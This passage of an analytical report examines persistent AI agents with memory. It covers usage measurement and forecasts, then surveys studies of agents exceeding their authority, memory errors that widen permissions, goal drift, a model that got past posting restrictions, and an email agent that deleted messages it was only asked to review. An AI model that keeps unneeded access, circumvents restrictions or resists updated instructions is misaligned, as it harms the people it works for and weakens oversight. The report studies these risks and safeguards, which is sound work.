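| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office assistant that remembers preferences | Yes | 900 | 9,000 | 0.1 billion | 150 |
| Coding agent that starts blank | No | 80 | 800 | 2.4 billion | 1,600 |
| Scheduled check that starts blank | No | 10 | 30,000 | 0.1 billion | 250 |
| Research agent with lasting notes | Yes | 10 | 200 | 3.4 billion | 1,000 |
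| Share with continuity | | 91% | 23% | 58% | 38% |

The firm could truthfully report that nine in ten employees use an agent with continuity, or that three-quarters of its agent runs have none. If it ran its scheduled checks twice as often, the share of runs with continuity would fall from 23% to 13%, although no agent's memory would have changed. If it counted the hours agents were on call instead of the hours they worked, the 910 agents with saved state would each count for 168 hours a week, and their share would be close to 100%.

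Real usage can be just as uneven. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users at OpenAI have bills of up to $23,000 a day, nearly ten times the median. If ten such people switched to agents with lasting notes, those agents' share of tokens could change noticeably while their share of users stayed almost the same.

The share of users best shows how many people have an agent that remembers them, and the share of tokens better shows how computing is used. Neither measures how much the saved state matters, since a preferred font counts the same as permission to make payments. A survey of persistent agents would need to report what they save as well as how many there are.

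### The cases for early and late arrival

Several forecasts predict when agents will be able to do longer tasks, but not how many agents will retain state. Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026 proved too low. In April, Lee calculated that a doubling time of six or seven months would bring week-long tasks in 2027 and month-long ones in 2028. The week-long tasks came early. Both forecasts started from METR's trend, so their errors aren't independent evidence that forecasters are generally too cautious.

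*Artificial Id* describes AI as already moving from bounded tasks toward systems that keep state and adapt across tasks, but it doesn't predict when most agents will work this way.

The case for continuity becoming normal early is strongest for ordinary users. Saving preferences takes few resources, the software exists, and vendors can switch it on for everyone. Measured by share of users, continuity could become normal well before the work-month dates in the table, and perhaps already has among people who use agents regularly.

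Faster AI research could also bring more demanding forms of continuity sooner. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that builds better AI.) METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. The doubling time of 3.6 months may already include some of this acceleration, so halving it to account for METR's estimate could count the same acceleration twice.

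OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Such a system would presumably have to remember the results of one experiment when planning the next. If the horizon in METR's tests grows at the faster pace, it would reach about 870 hours by then, or more than five work months. If it instead starts at three hours of real work and doubles every seven months, it would reach only about 15 hours, or two working days. OpenAI's target looks much easier to reach under the first projection.

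People who expect this to happen later can point to the difference between how agents perform on tests and on the job. None of Hong's six models met Epoch's employee standard, and Faisal reports that the gap Naam measures between forecasts and real work has roughly tripled since June. That gap is measured at 80% reliability, the more relevant standard for an unsupervised agent. Firms have another reason to wait, because several of the memory experiments showed little or no benefit from carrying more information forward.

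The memory results may soon be out of date, however. Li and colleagues note that developers train models to solve tasks from scratch, not to use notes from earlier tasks. If developers start training their best models to use such notes, those models could benefit far more than the agents in these experiments did. Permissions may take longer to change, because a firm may need months of records before it trusts an agent to keep access to its customers' accounts, even though it can install a better model in an afternoon.

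## What continuity changes for supervision and for the accumulation of power

Some researchers worry that a long-running agent could gain a great deal of power, meaning the ability to affect what happens, through steps that each look harmless. For example, a firm gives an agent a little power when it lets the agent keep access to customers' accounts. Information, money and influence over people are other forms of power.

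This can happen only if the gains from one task are still available in the next. Suppose every task adds a gain *g*, and a share *r* of the agent's holdings survives from each task to the next. After *n* tasks, the agent holds

*g*(1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*^(*n* − 1)).

If nothing survives, the total is *g*, however many tasks the agent does. If everything survives, a thousand tasks bring 1,000*g*. If nine-tenths survives, the total never exceeds 10*g*, so even an incomplete reset can limit accumulation, provided it happens regularly. Accumulating power therefore seems to require continuity, though the gains that survive don't have to be in the agent's memory.

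### Information, permission and aims

An agent can carry over *information*, such as which colleague approves requests quickly; *permission*, such as the right to send email without a clerk's approval; or an *aim*, meaning a tendency to favour some outcomes over others.

Deleting the agent's notes removes information, including any aim that somebody wrote into them, but usually leaves permissions in place, because they belong to accounts outside the agent. Tendencies that the model acquired in training are stored in its weights and return in every new session, though a blank start can remove what the agent has collected because of them.

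### A slight preference for extra access

Suppose the furniture shop's mailbox agent does ten jobs a day and can request temporary access to other systems, such as the folder of invoices. In 2% of jobs, it keeps access that it no longer needs. On average, that is one extra permission every five days, or 50 in a year of 250 working days. What the shop finds at the end of the year depends on what it resets each night:

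| | Shop withdraws extra access nightly | Shop leaves extra access in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Shop deletes notes nightly** | 0.2 extra permissions on an average evening | 50 extra permissions, which the agent can use if the harness lists them |
| **Shop keeps notes** | 0.2 extra permissions, and notes on how to get more | 50 extra permissions, and notes on what each is good for |

Whether access is withdrawn determines how many permissions the agent has, while the notes affect how well it can use them. Reading transcripts would be a poor way to notice the problem. A clerk who reviews 20 of the year's jobs at random has a 33% chance of seeing a case (1 − 0.98²⁰), and that case would look minor because the agent had a good reason to request the access.

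The 2% is invented, but agents do sometimes take more access than they need. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut outside the agent's authority. In one example, an agent drafting a follow-up email already has the contact record it needs, but can also search a manager's mailbox. The most capable models exceeded their authority in 43% to 61% of runs, mostly by collecting too much data early on, although nobody was attacking or misleading them.

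These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because Cao and colleagues designed every task to be tempting and kept only those where the agent took the shortcut in at least two of eight trial runs. People who checked 20 of the tasks judged the permitted route feasible in only 14. The shortcuts also helped with the task, so taking them isn't evidence that an agent seeks power for its own sake. But the shop's agent would still end up with 50 extra permissions, whatever its reason for keeping them.

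### Gains outside the agent, and agents that don't use them

An agent that remembers nothing can still inherit gains through files, accounts and other systems. In *Artificial Id*, for example, each controller that took over a simulated bacterium's body received no record of earlier events, but it inherited the body's position, heading and speed, and often started close to food.

An agent can accumulate power even if nothing inside it carries over between runs, as long as its gains last somewhere that later runs can reach. A firm that wipes an agent's notes every night but leaves its accounts open has only partly reset it, because later runs can still use whatever those accounts hold.

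Permissions can also grow through mistakes in the notes, even if the agent has no preference for more access. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) had one model keep notes on who could do what in a simulated organisation, and another act on those notes. In one case, an approver let a buyer order lunches and coffee from a supplier, then narrowed this to lunches. A purchasing record later listed the supplier under lunches and reception refreshments. The note-keeping model treated this as permission, and the other model ordered the refreshments.

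When the first model updated structured notes one session at a time, the notes wrongly authorised up to 45.4% of forbidden requests. The second model carried out these forbidden requests in 99.0% of trials, but in only one of 390 trials after the researchers corrected the notes. The errors mostly widened permissions. On average across purchasing, cybersecurity and finance, agents carried out 27.7% of forbidden requests and failed to carry out 5.5% of permitted ones.

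These cases were synthetic and deliberately included misleading statements. But Cerruti and colleagues also cite a real failure from February 2026. An email agent lost its owner's instruction to ask before acting when the harness compacted its transcript. The agent then deleted more than 200 messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

Continuity isn't enough for an agent to accumulate power either. The agent must tend to use what it keeps, and people must leave it in place. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that training produces a strong tendency of this kind by default. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, that developers might train models on runs of a week or a month at most. Wiblin, the podcast's host, summarised the natural prediction: models learn to grab short-term reward and don't develop the ambitious long-term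 goals that power-seeking requires. Shah still considers such goals plausible enough to work on preventing them.

This is a good reason to doubt that today's agents are pursuing power over the course of months, though the reason would be weaker if developers trained on much longer runs. It is less reassuring about the furniture shop, because an agent can keep access in 2% of jobs without seeking power. A model could learn that habit from short tasks in which extra access helped.

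### Do aims stay stable?

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents stick to an assigned goal over a long run. Four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, managed a fund in a simulated stock market. Their instructions set one goal, such as minimising carbon emissions, but they also received news articles and emails promoting another, such as profit. Each stock served only one of the two goals, so the agent's trades showed which one it was following. When the instructions simply stated profit as the goal, the models' drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 (no drift) to 1. More forceful instructions greatly reduced the drift.

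Arike and colleagues also tested for what they call intrinsification, in which a means such as making money or gaining power becomes a permanent aim. The agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so almost perfectly, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, whereas GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Agents were worse at selling the stocks they had bought for profit than at choosing new ones.

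Agents seemed to drift because they continued the pattern of their earlier actions, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. Transcript length didn't seem to be the main cause, since drift fell when the researchers replaced the profit phase with filler of the same length.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the stock-trading test with newer models, running each condition ten times. They measured drift at each step as

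0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget.

An agent with 80% of its budget in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones would score 0.2. Every newer model stayed at or near zero for 30 steps. When each model took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the experiments.

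When the inherited run included a long temporary goal, most models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they already held. Similarly, the shop's agent can do each new job properly and still keep what it acquired for an old one.

An agent's aim can also be too stable. Menon and colleagues rewrote the agents' instructions after 15 steps to set the opposite goal, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. So a supervisor who edits an agent's instructions but keeps its transcript can't assume that the agent will follow the new ones.

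*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 12 consecutive requests under a fixed rule, while comments in the code contained arguments against it. When the rule put speed ahead of security, GPT-5 mini broke it in none of the ten runs at the start and in all ten by the ninth request. Agents mostly drifted towards security and privacy, which many employers would welcome. But an employer who checked only the first request would have missed the later violations.

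Saved preferences can also act like aims. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong et al., 2026) tested eight models that had been given memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or care with money, on tasks where those traits were irrelevant. The memories worsened the tool settings that agents chose in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. The study refined its scenarios to bring out the effect, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use.

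Drift can have different causes, which need different repairs. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes between an aim missing from the agent's later contexts and one that is present but no longer connected to the thing it concerns. If a summary drops the clerk's rule about late orders, the harness should insert it again. If the rule is there but the agent doesn't connect it to order 118, repeating it may not help.

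All these tests are short compared with months of service, and they mostly use models that developers have since replaced. They show that an agent's aims can shift, or fail to shift when they should, but not how often either happens in an agent that has been working for months.

### A drive that adapts on purpose

*Artificial Id* proposes an internal drive that would keep adapting to experience, and the simulated bacteria show both the appeal and the danger. Most of the adaptive populations recovered after the sensor was reversed, while those that could no longer adapt spent less than 1% of their time near food. But in an earlier version of the experiment, the population settled on a constant backward push that happened to keep the body near food. The designer had expected it to steer by the sensors, which would have worked better.

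The paper lists nine risks of persistent agents. It counts two as demonstrated (unintended strategies and changes of behaviour during operation) and a third as implied. It did not test the other six, which include agents exceeding their authority and copies that survive a shutdown. Each condition had only three independent runs.

Its main recommendation, which doesn't depend on the bacteria, is to keep permissions, credentials and the record of actions outside the part of the system that adapts. Experience can then change what an agent attempts without changing what it is allowed to do. The same rule would help the furniture shop. The agent could request access to the invoices, and a separate program would end that access when the job was done.

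### From approving steps to reviewing outcomes

Nobody can approve every action of an agent that works through the night, so supervision shifts towards reviewing results. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why checking individual actions also protects less on long runs. When the company gave staff limited access to a model built for such runs, they saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed.

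In one case, a model was instructed to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat system. After about an hour, it found a way past its restrictions and published them on a public website, as the benchmark's rules required. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, steps that could each look acceptable added up to something nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it for the user to inspect. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be low severity. It then restored limited access and, as of July, had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks.

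A monitor of this kind can still miss harm that appears only across many runs. The shop's 50 extra permissions would come from about 50 separate jobs, each of which might pass. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent with long-term memory may drift over hundreds or thousands of interactions without a detectable anomaly at any single step. It cites simulations in which behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, but treats that number as a rough order of magnitude. If each wake-up counts as one interaction, an agent that wakes every half hour would reach 1,000 in about three weeks, while one that wakes six times a week would need more than three years.

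Supervisors therefore have to check what has accumulated as well as what happened in each run. For the shop, a monthly list of the agent's permissions would be quicker to read than a month of transcripts and much more likely to reveal the problem.

### Short tests, long service

Tests before release have the same limitation. Ding and colleagues found that realistic benchmarks of agents' actions generally reset identity, consent and permissions between tasks, and that almost none test recovery from a bad entry in memory. If a failure appears only after an agent has accumulated notes from 200 runs, repeating a test that starts without notes won't reveal it.

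OpenAI recommends limited deployment under close monitoring and turning each failure into a new test. This works for problems that appear within weeks. A problem that takes a year to develop will probably appear after the model has been replaced, and the new model will start with the old notes and permissions. The takeover experiments suggest that developers should test this handover separately. Cerruti and colleagues also found that two models acting on notes with errors took forbidden actions at almost the same rate, so installing a better model may not undo the effects of an old mistake.

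### A record that people can inspect

Continuity also gives supervisors something to examine. If the shop's agent keeps a dated list of its permissions and the reason for each, the clerk can see in December why it gained access to the invoices in March. An agent that starts blank might keep the access but lose the reason for it. In the experiments on false permissions, the researchers could find errors in structured notes before any agent acted on them, and correcting the notes almost eliminated the forbidden actions.

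Someone has to keep the record accurate, though. Rebuilding the notes from the full history every three sessions cut the average rate of forbidden actions from 27.7% to 4.3%, without increasing the number of legitimate actions blocked. In one purchasing test, however, the rate was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading statements and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. Users may also not know what is in the record. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 memory entries from real use, which found that the system had created 96% of them without the user explicitly asking.

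### What the survey asks of a lasting agent

Ding and colleagues propose five properties that a system should preserve as its saved state changes. For the mailbox agent, they would mean roughly this:

| Property | In the furniture shop |
| --- | --- |
| Authority never silently grows | Permission to read invoices doesn't turn into permission to pay them |
| Information stays within its scope | Notes on one customer's complaint don't influence replies to another |
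| Deletion reaches every copy | A deleted address also disappears from summaries |
| Each item keeps its source | The agent can tell the clerk's instructions from text in a customer's email |
| Actions lead back to the state behind them | If a note proves wrong, the clerk can find every email that relied on it |

Researchers have paid much less attention to rollback, which means restoring an earlier state after something goes wrong, than to authority or forgetting. Of the 435 works in the survey, 27 deal with rollback, 72 with authority and 66 with forgetting, though these counts depend on how the survey selected and coded its sources.

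Some of the requirements also conflict. A log that nobody can alter is good for audits, but it can prevent the shop from honouring a customer's deletion request. Rollback can restore the agent's notes but can't unsend an email. After a rollback or a crash, the agent can also send the same email twice.

In a small pilot, Ding and colleagues tested seven systems on events such as restarts, deletion requests and withdrawn permissions. A program with fixed rules met all 15 obligations, such as recording a deletion or reporting which permissions were current. Three systems that stored plain text and used a small language model each met seven, and a version of the memory software Mem0 met three. The researchers caution that these results are not evidence about deployed products in general.

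A system with no memory passed all 41 checks for faults such as revealing deleted information, but met none of the 15 obligations. It could neither leak a customer's old address nor record that the customer had asked to have it deleted.
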